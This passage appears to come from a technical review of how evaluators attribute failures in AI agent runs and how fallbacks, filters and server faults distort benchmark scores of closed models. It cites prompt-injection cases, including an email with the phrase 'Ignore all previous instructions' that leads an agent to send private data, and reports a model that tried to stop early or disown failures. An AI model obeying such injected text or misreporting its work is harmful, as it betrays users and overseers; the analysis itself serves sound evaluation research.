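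Chance can also raise a step's score. If an unrepaired run has a 28% chance of succeeding when restarted, three replacements that have no effect will still produce at least one success 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the replaced step caused the failure, and CausalFlow has no placebo condition whose success rate could be subtracted.

Most of CausalFlow's repairs were never tested with a real re-run. Bonagiri and colleagues report that the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. They executed and tested the repaired code for the 201 programming repairs, but a language model predicted or graded the outcome of the other 354. They checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks by hand and agreed with the model in 91% and 86% of the cases they could decide. These checks support most of the claimed repairs, but they do not show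 that the steps CausalFlow flagged caused the failures.

### Drawing a step again

Instead of writing a replacement for a step, an evaluator can have the agent make the same decision again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps all steps before step k unchanged, draws step k again from the same model with the same input, and runs the system forward many times. The effect of step k is the difference between the failure rate of these runs and the outcome of the original run.

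Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, which it follows in 40% of attempts. In the observed run, it looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If an evaluator re-runs the pipeline from the decision, the agent issues the refund in 40% of the re-runs. If the evaluator keeps the original decision and re-runs the pipeline from the refund call, the agent issues the refund every time.

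But resampling the harmless lookup also reduces the failure rate to 40%, because every later step runs again, including the decision. We therefore can't tell the lookup from the decision by the size of the effect. Shah chooses the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision. Resampling after that step no longer rescues the run. This is close to TraceElephant's rule, which attributes the failure to the point at which it becomes inevitable, but Shah replaces the expert's judgment with a measurement.

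The method misses errors that a component makes every time. If the museum retriever uses a fixed search algorithm, it will return the same wrong page on every attempt, so drawing the step again will show no effect. The evaluator then has to supply a different page. Shah's software also allows this, along with changes to an agent's action, its history or the model it uses.

So far the evidence for the method comes only from synthetic cases. Shah built small artificial processes with known causes and checked that the software found them. In one, the method correctly identified the middle of three steps as the cause of the outcome. This is a sensible check of the calculations, but it does not show how often the method would find the right step when a real agent fails. Shah also leaves out tools with real side effects, such as payments.

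### Dividing responsibility between components

When two components both contribute to failures, the gains from fixing each one separately may not add up to the gain from fixing both. The weak-retriever pipeline scores 54%. It would score 90% with a perfect retriever, 60% with a perfect reader and 100% with both. The separate gains of 36 and 6 points total 42, but fixing both components gains 46. The other four points come from questions on which both components fail (40% × 10% = 4%), which repairing only one would not fix.

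The Shapley value divides the whole shortfall. Let N be the set of n components and v(S) the success rate when the components in S have been repaired. The share of component i is:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of components that does not include i. The first bracket is the proportion of all repair orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. The second bracket is the gain from repairing i when the components in S already work.

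With two components there are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

| Order of repair | Gain from retriever | Gain from reader |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever, then reader | 90 − 54 = 36 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Reader, then retriever | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 54 = 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 38 | 8 |

The retriever is assigned 38 of the missing 46 points and the reader 8. Each figure includes half of the four points that the two components lose together. In the weak-reader pipeline, the two values are reversed.

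These numbers require four measurements, including the success rate with both components repaired. An evaluator can take them by giving the reader correct pages and by replacing its answers with correct ones. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so an eight-component pipeline has 256 and a 20-step run has more than a million. Shah therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

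Shah tested this on an artificial failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points, so each step's exact share is 45.5 points. The software estimated 44 and 45 points for these steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would have credited the first step with 91 points and the second with 70.

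An even split describes the average effect of the two repairs, and a developer may still have good reason to make the easier one first.

### How much re-running improves attribution

TraceElephant gave its investigator the full trace and the correct answer. Letting the investigator also re-run parts of the system raised its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about two more correct attributions in each of the three systems studied. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

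The way they used re-runs probably explains some of this small gain. According to Chen and colleagues, the investigator first read the trace and named up to three candidate steps, along with the output it would have expected from each. The software then replayed the task up to a candidate step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected error, and observed the next three steps. The re-runs therefore could not find the right step unless the investigator had already named it as a candidate.

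The researchers also did not let the runs finish. They had found that longer runs added more unrelated variation, and that correcting one step often did not save a long run because the system had deeper design problems. Their test therefore shows whether an agent behaves better for three steps after a change, but not whether the change would have made the task succeed.

How much running code helps also depends on the model investigating the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared three models on failures in software tasks, giving them text only, read-only access to the files, or a sandbox in which they could run code and tests. The models did not all gain equally from the sandbox. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, came close to human agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

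Re-runs have been more useful for creating labels. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. To make each one, the researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject one error and let the system continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains on the dataset, they keep the new run only if it fails. The responsible agent and step are known from the start, so experts do not have to agree on them afterward.

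*AgenTracer* (2025) had already used injected errors and counterfactual re-runs to label failures automatically. *Who&When Pro* argues that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the part before the injected error can also change. Its own exact replay keeps that part unchanged.

However, injected errors may differ from those agents make themselves. A method trained on them could learn to recognize text that doesn't fit its surroundings, which would help less with finding a plausible early mistake by the planning agent. Keeping only the runs that fail also selects for errors that were enough to cause failure on their own. If some of the successful runs would have failed on a second attempt without an injected error, a few failures will be wrongly labeled as caused by the injection. Re-running the successful runs unchanged would show how often this happens.

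### Is the restored run the same run?

All of these methods assume that a restored system behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so that only the tools introduced chance, and set the tools to fail at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. At 24 points they saved the state of the environment and restored it into five new processes, all started with the same random seed.

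The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical byte for byte, so comparing them did not reveal a problem.

The cause was the random number generator. A seed determines a sequence of numbers, and a program takes the next one each time it needs a random choice. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state, the original run had already used part of its sequence, but the copies started again at the beginning, so a tool call that failed in the original could succeed in all five copies. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original at all 24 points.

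The differences never changed the final grade, because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded. An evaluator who checked only the final results would have concluded that the restoration was perfect. The experiment used no language model, so it does not show how much such differences affect a real agent, which might abandon its plan after one failed call.

Restoration failed in a different way in a second environment, AppWorld, where the program kept using a database in memory instead of the files the researchers had restored. It gave no error message, and the researchers noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

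Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with nothing changed. None of the methods they reviewed reports one, including CausalFlow, Causal Agent Replay, TraceElephant and Who&When Pro. Without a certificate, a comparison between two copies of the same restored state can still be fair, because both copies share any defect, but its result can't be connected to the failure that actually happened. ReplayRCA, which was not in their review, comes closer to this standard because its environment is deterministic and its software checks every recorded response before making a change.

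### What each level of access permits

A developer who reaches a closed model through an API can run most of these tests. The developer can save and restore their own pipeline, tools and files, and can send the model the recorded input again, with or without a change, as many times as they can afford. This yields two distributions of outcomes to compare, which is all that ReplayRCA's score and Shah's method require. Someone using a chat app can only ask the question again, because the app's maker controls the intermediate steps.

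Exact replay is harder with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated three requests to a model on another company's servers, using the same text and seed. None of the four answers they could compare matched the original, while all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The sample is small, and the hosting company may have ignored the seed. Shah also found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

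With exact replay, an unchanged re-run always reproduces the failure, so any difference after an edit must come from the edit. Without exact replay, the evaluator needs many runs to distinguish the edit's effect from chance. Running 50 continuations from each step of a 66-step run would take 3,300 continuations, plus the controls. Canale and Soulis chose small models for the agents in their failed runs partly to keep the continuations fast and reproducible. Open-weight models produced 66% of the failures. The models that diagnosed the failures could be closed, since they only had to read a trace and propose an action.

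Methods that use token probabilities need more access. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, try to explain why an agent took a particular action by showing the model its history one piece at a time. After each piece, they calculate the probability of the action the agent eventually took. The gain from piece i is:

g(i) = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

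Suppose the museum reader would write "1926" with probability 0.05 after seeing only the question, and 0.80 after also seeing the retrieved page. The page's gain is log 0.80 − log 0.05, or about 2.8 with natural logarithms. To find the sentences responsible, Qian and colleagues then measure how far the probability falls when they remove each sentence, and how high it stays when the model sees only that sentence.

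In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email, which contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. The method gave the highest score to the email and, within it, to the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions". Such a result explains why the model chose an action, but it does not establish that a different action would have made the whole task succeed. An evaluator investigating a failure would still have to continue the run with the different action.

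The calculation requires the probability of an action that the evaluator specifies, and recent closed models apparently do not provide this probability. Qian and colleagues used the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. One alternative they tested also requires gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's input would affect its output. An evaluator can compute gradients only with the model's weights. This method ran out of memory on the longer cases.

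Their evidence is limited to eight runs they constructed for the purpose. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have influenced the agent. In 94% of the tests, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked. Simply removing one sentence at a time achieved 81%. The marks are themselves judgments based on reading the traces.

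## Which component of a closed commercial product gave the answer?

A developer using an API sends a single request to a closed model, but the maker's computers may process that request through a pipeline. Michaelov and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of separating the model's contribution from that of the rest of the pipeline.

### What may stand between a request and an answer

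The table lists components that can affect an answer and what the companies disclose about them. The entries on system prompts and default decoding methods come from Michaelov and colleagues, who reviewed the companies' documentation in early 2026. The other entries are based mainly on documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Component | How it can change the answer | What the makers disclose |
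|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds instructions that the user did not write | Most chat products hide it, but Anthropic publishes part of Claude's |
| Input and output filters | Block a request or an answer | Anthropic and OpenAI name subjects their filters cover, such as cybersecurity and biology |
| Router or fallback | Passes the request to another model | Anthropic says it tells users when another model answers for Claude Fable 5 |
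| Hidden reasoning | Leads the model toward one answer or another | Claude Haiku 5.5 returns a summary if the developer requests one |
| Web search and other tools | Add text for the model to work from | API developers see the tool calls, while app users see what the app displays |
| Decoding settings | Determine which token the system picks | Makers generally do not state the default method, and GPT-6 accepts no temperature setting when it reasons |

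A fixed model name identifies only some of a product's components. According to a Japanese analysis of Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* (2026), the weights and configuration behind a name such as "claude-opus-4-8" stay the same. The software that serves the model, the chat app's system prompt, and the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, can change.

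These surroundings can greatly affect a score. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks in fields such as law, engineering and finance. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of them in Claude Code, 18.4% in a simple harness the researchers wrote, and 20.4% in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. But the researchers found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses.

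Settings in a maker's API can also affect a model's score. OpenAI objected to the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning run by the ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI said Sol beat Claude Opus 5 when Sol was run with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings. Much of the discussion concerned compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long run so the model can continue. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that general settings available to every API user are fair. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

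### Two models under one name

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, showed how hard it can be to tell which model a test has measured. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released together, are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity organizations with some of its safeguards lifted, and made Fable 5 available to everyone with classifiers that checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distill the model (train a competing model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

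Anthropic's own apps worked that way, but the API refused flagged requests, which developers could choose to retry on Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, adds that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log event, not in the answer itself. The same question to "Claude Fable 5" could therefore get Fable 5's answer, Opus 4.8's answer or none.

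Anthropic gave two main reasons for the filters. First, a model this good at finding and exploiting software flaws could help criminals in ways that a search engine could not, and the same was increasingly true of biology. Second, distillation could spread nearly the same abilities to models released without safeguards. The company said it had made the filters broader than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner. For the time being, most questions about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. In its August post on the biology filters, Anthropic defended this choice on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

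Anthropic also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience" than a refusal. This is surely right for someone who wants help with a biology assignment. But an evaluator can easily spot a refusal in a set of test results, and has to search the logs to identify a substitute answer. Anthropic itself turned the fallback off when it measured how well the cybersecurity filters worked, and reported that Fable 5 then made no progress on the attack tasks.

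The company estimated that the filters would act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Evaluators triggered them much more often, because tests contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use. According to Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with a model), cited in Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through after a refusal. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate on the coding test ProgramBench at 100%.

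Switching models in the middle of a run also makes failures harder to attribute. If Opus 4.8 takes over at step 20 and the run fails at step 30, the decisive step may still be one that Fable 5 took earlier. An evaluator can investigate this only if the trace records which model took each step.

### How four evaluators scored Fable 5

Evaluators had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count toward Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines ten tests into one index, counted such answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which covers tests in law, finance, coding and science, also used the fallback to Opus 4.8 because the API refused so many requests. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. *Agents' Last Exam* separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that involved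 Opus 4.8. ARC Prize did not run its verified tests.

| Evaluator | Treatment of flagged requests | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9 on its index, first place |
| Vals AI | Counted Opus 4.8's answers, then separately counted refusals as failures | Vals Index: 75.14%, then 74.92%. GPQA Diamond: 93.18%, then 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated tasks by whether Opus 4.8 took part | 22.8% without Opus 4.8, 17.6% with it, 22.0% combined |
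| ARC Prize | Ran no verified tests | None |

All of these results are for the June version. The US government restricted access to the model on June 12, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The version that returned in July had added safeguards, which Mercor found had lowered one coding score.

ARC Prize objected to Anthropic's data storage rule, not to the filters. Anthropic required all Fable 5 inputs and outputs to be stored for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private and requires every company whose model it tests to agree to store no data. It later tested another Anthropic model, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest at the time.

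### What the GPQA scores can tell

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, many of them in the subjects that Fable 5's filters covered. Let F be the share of all questions that Fable 5 answered correctly itself, d the share it refused, and p the share of those refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. If both of Vals AI's scores come from the same answers, then:

Score with fallback: F + d × p = 93.18%

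Score with refusals as failures: F = 55.56%

Subtracting gives d × p = 37.6%. So on more than a third of all questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then gave the right answer, which counted toward Fable 5's 93.18%.

The two scores do not fully determine how often Fable 5 refused. If Opus 4.8 got every refused question right, Fable 5 refused 37.6% of the test and got 89% of the rest right. If Opus 4.8 made all the errors, Fable 5 refused 44.4%. The true refusal rate is presumably somewhere between. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) appears to give that model a score of 92.42% on the same test when it worked alone. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the refused questions, Fable 5 refused about 41% of the test and got about 94% of the rest right.

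Neither of Fable 5's published scores shows whether it is better at science than Opus 4.8. The gap between Fable 5's 93.18% and Opus 4.8's 92.42% is well within the error of about two points that Vals AI reports for each score, and much of the higher score came from Opus 4.8. The 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place, fairly describes what a developer would get from the API with no fallback, but it is far too low as an estimate of the model's scientific knowledge.

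Artificial Analysis's results are less ambiguous because it published fallback rates. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions for it. Those answers could have contributed between zero and nine points to Fable 5's score. If Opus 4.8 got about 46% of them right, close to its score on the whole test, it contributed about four points. Fable 5 would then have got about 54% of the questions it answered itself right, so its lead was probably real.

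Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly in biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly every question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* draws the same conclusion about the model's capabilities in general, which seems too strong. The safeguards did not affect most subjects, and Vals AI's overall index fell by only 0.22 points when refusals counted as failures. The article's better point is that a score taken with the safeguards off would describe a product that the public cannot use.

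### A discrepancy in Agents' Last Exam

The three pass rates for Agents' Last Exam make it possible to calculate how many tasks involved Opus 4.8. Let x be the share of tasks diverted to it, wholly or partly. Then:

22.8 × (1 − x) + 17.6 × x = 22.0

This gives x = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. Rounding in the published figures could change x only to between about 13% and 17%. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports the evaluators as saying that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. At that rate, the combined score would have been 21.0%, not 22.0%.

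Sun and colleagues' main results table lists the combined 22.0% for Fable 5 but no refusal rate. Huang (2026), a core contributor to the benchmark, says the team confirmed "the downgrade of Claude Fable 5" but also gives no number.

The figures may disagree because they come from different sets of runs. Suppose Fable 5 completed 101 of the 152 public tasks alone and the other 51, or 34%, were diverted. Then 23 passes in the first group and 9 in the second would give 22.8% and 17.6%, and 21.1% combined. The published 22.0% would be about 33.4 passes out of 152. Because that isn't a whole number, the published figure probably averages repeated runs of some tasks, which the other two figures may not do. Alternatively, "refused" may include tasks in which a filter flagged a request but Opus 4.8 contributed nothing that the evaluators counted. Neither explanation is confirmed, so the share of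 diverted tasks remains uncertain.

It is also unclear whether Fable 5 with Claude Code did worse than GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% with OpenAI's Codex harness. With 152 tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of more than three points, and the two systems differ in both model and harness. The comparison with Opus 4.8, which passed 15.8%, is cleaner because it also ran in Claude Code. All these scores are now old, and Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on the benchmark with 38.2%.

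### Diverted questions are a different kind of question

The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% may not be due only to the use of Opus 4.8, because the filters chose tasks by subject. The two groups might have had different pass rates even if Fable 5 had done every task.

A small test by seconds0 gives an idea of how uneven the selection was. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, to both models. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The filters on Fable 5 blocked 43:

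| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The filters blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, and they blocked no computer security questions. These rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions. Still, dropping the blocked questions would remove all the high-school biology from this test.

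One remedy is to compare models only on the tasks that Fable 5 did itself. Another model's results can also show whether the diverted tasks were harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on all tasks, so the 23.8% probably covers only the tasks that Fable 5 did alone. If so, GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both groups, and the drop to 17.6% on the diverted tasks is more likely due to the weaker substitute model than to harder tasks. But if 51 tasks were diverted, the 17.6% has a standard error of about five points, and chance could explain the whole drop.

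### A safeguard that users were not meant to notice

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 also described a filter that worked in secret. It applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building the software that trains them. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original text. There would be no notice and no fallback to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answer was by one of several methods:

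- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's activations as it runs, to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which can change the model's behavior without retraining the whole model.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also did not want to help those most willing to break its rules against using Claude to develop competing models. The company may have preferred a hidden block because a visible one shows people which wording to avoid.

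This would have been worse for an evaluator than any fallback. Someone who tested Fable 5 on training a language model could have recorded a low score with nothing in the logs to explain it, and would have blamed the model or perhaps their own harness. 0.03% of all traffic could still be a large share of the traffic from people who study how well AI does AI research.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected on the day of the launch in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they were frustrating. But Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned AI", and said the policy looked more like protecting a commercial lead than safety. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a weaker model here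 too. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued more broadly in posts quoted by Fortune (2026) that restricting such abilities slows science, including AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic backed down within two days, telling WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement. In the revised system card, a fallback to an Opus model replaces the hidden safeguard, as Lambert had suggested. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

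The change matters for Vals AI's later tests. In September the company gave Claude Fable 5.1, the next version, five tasks in autonomous language-model research. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 at 32.10%. Under the original policy, nobody outside Anthropic could have known whether 35.03% was the best the model could do.

### Working out from outside which component acted

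When a product does not show which component refused a request, outsiders sometimes use timing to work it out. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals on biosecurity tests came almost instantly. It inferred that an input filter had blocked the requests before the model began to answer. On LatchBio's other tests, most refusals came later, so something other than an immediate input block was probably responsible.

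LatchBio also found that the harness affected how often Fable 5.1 refused. On one biology benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 mostly showed the reverse pattern. The filters may react to a harness's instructions and tool descriptions as well as to the task. A refusal rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, filters and harness.

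By September, a score could also include answers from three models. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Opus 5 has its own filters, which match Fable 5's except that they allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's Opus 5 system card. A request diverted from Fable 5.1 could therefore be refused a second time.

This time Vals AI reported how many tasks used a fallback, which makes the scores much easier to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallbacks and 79.03% when the 23 of 267 tasks that used one counted as failures. The difference of 5.99 points is 16 tasks. So runs with a fallback succeeded on 16 of 23 tasks, or 70%, and Fable 5.1 alone succeeded on 211 of the other 244, or 86%, though the tasks that used a fallback may have been harder.

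The same question applies to other companies' products. Mozilla, for example, noted fallbacks in the index score for OpenAI's Sol. For newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, readers can separate the named model's work from a substitute's only if the evaluator states which fallbacks were on, how many tasks they handled and how many of those succeeded.

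## When a closed product gets worse, who can find the cause?

A product can get worse while its name and its model's weights stay the same, because a fault or a new setting elsewhere in the system can lower the quality of the answers. Software engineers call this a regression. Anyone with comparable results from before and after can detect a regression. Finding the cause is harder, because it requires identifying the component that changed and showing that the change caused the loss.

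Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two sets of regressions, one from 2025 and one from 2026. It says neither involved a change to the model weights.

### Three faults in the servers

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three faults in the computers and software that run the models. The faults overlapped in late August.

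The first fault, which began on August 5, sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and this produced worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-ups, so two people with the same question could have very different experiences for a whole session.

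The second fault came from an August 25 misconfiguration of the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users writing in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others saw obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's models computed probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, ran some operations at 32 bits. Different operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it fixed what it thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most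 probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

In the museum example, losing the top token would remove 1962 and leave a 75% chance of 1926 and a 25% chance of 1936. The answer would always be wrong, even though the weights gave the correct year the highest probability.

This bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), and its behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it only for Claude Haiku 3.5. The company also rolled back the change for Opus 3, where users' reports were consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4, where it never reproduced the problem.

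Outsiders could have looked for the cause by comparing hosts. Amazon and Google also offer Claude on their own platforms, and the second and third faults did not occur there. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A large enough difference between Anthropic's API and Google's platform would have suggested that the problem was in the servers rather than the weights. But in early August, only a very large test could have detected the difference, because even if 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, the score on a test with one request per question would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

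Even with a clear difference, an outsider could not have determined whether the routing, the configuration or the compiler was at fault. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users could not check this, since a deliberate cut in quality and an accidental fault can produce equally bad answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained about Claude Code. Some canceled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. On April 23, the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three changes to the software around the model.

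| Change | In effect | Models | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Claude Code deletes old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
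| System prompt limits the length of text | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

Normally the model receives its earlier reasoning with each new request, so it has a record of why it made its edits. The second change was supposed to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning from every later request in that session. Claude kept working without a record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

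The third change was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found the 3% loss in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

Outsiders could have investigated these faults more easily than those of 2025. The API was working properly, so a developer could have given the same tasks to the same model in another harness and compared the results. Each of the three changes also altered the requests that Claude Code sends to the API, through the effort setting, an instruction to discard reasoning, or the system prompt. A user who recorded those requests before and after each change could in principle have seen the difference. To show which change made the product worse, the user would still have had to re-run tasks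 with and without each one.

InfoQ (2026) reports that one user found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Others noticed in detailed logs that Claude Code handed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which Anthropic did not mention in its account. Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were justified and that the models did not cause the problems. The conclusion about the models relies on Anthropic's own investigation.

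### What an audit of 6,852 sessions found

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) says that Laurenzo filed the complaint on GitHub in early April and that Ben Vanik analyzed the data. LeadDev quotes Laurenzo's conclusion that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

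Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) draws on 6,852 session files from four software projects, which contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Claude wrote the report from these logs. The table gives some of its measurements.

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
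| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals per 1,000 tool calls ("oh wait") | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures from the intermediate steps are good for detecting a change, and they describe a recognizable shift from reading code first to editing it straight away. One measure is weaker than it looks, because the script behind it may not have existed before March 8. Vanik wrote the script in response to the model trying to stop early or disown a failure, and it caught that behavior 173 times after March 8 and never before.

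The report also argued that the cause was Anthropic rationing reasoning, perhaps according to load, and that hiding the reasoning kept users from noticing. Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning in early March, and within a week the logs contained none. The report estimated the length of the reasoning from another field in the logs that closely tracked it, and calculated that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 600.

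Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The report's own estimates are consistent with this, since the typical reasoning block had already shrunk to about 720 characters in late February and changed little after the hiding began. Cherny named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. Opus 4.6 launched in February with adaptive thinking, which lets the model vary how long it reasons, and the default effort level fell to medium in early March.

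Anthropic later confirmed that lowering effort had been a mistake, which supports the report's general claim that reduced reasoning hurt users. But the confirmed changes do not explain most of what the audit measured. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, well before the effort change on March 4. The bug that deleted reasoning began on March 26, so it overlapped with only the last week of the logs, which end on April 1. The length limit came two weeks after the logs end.

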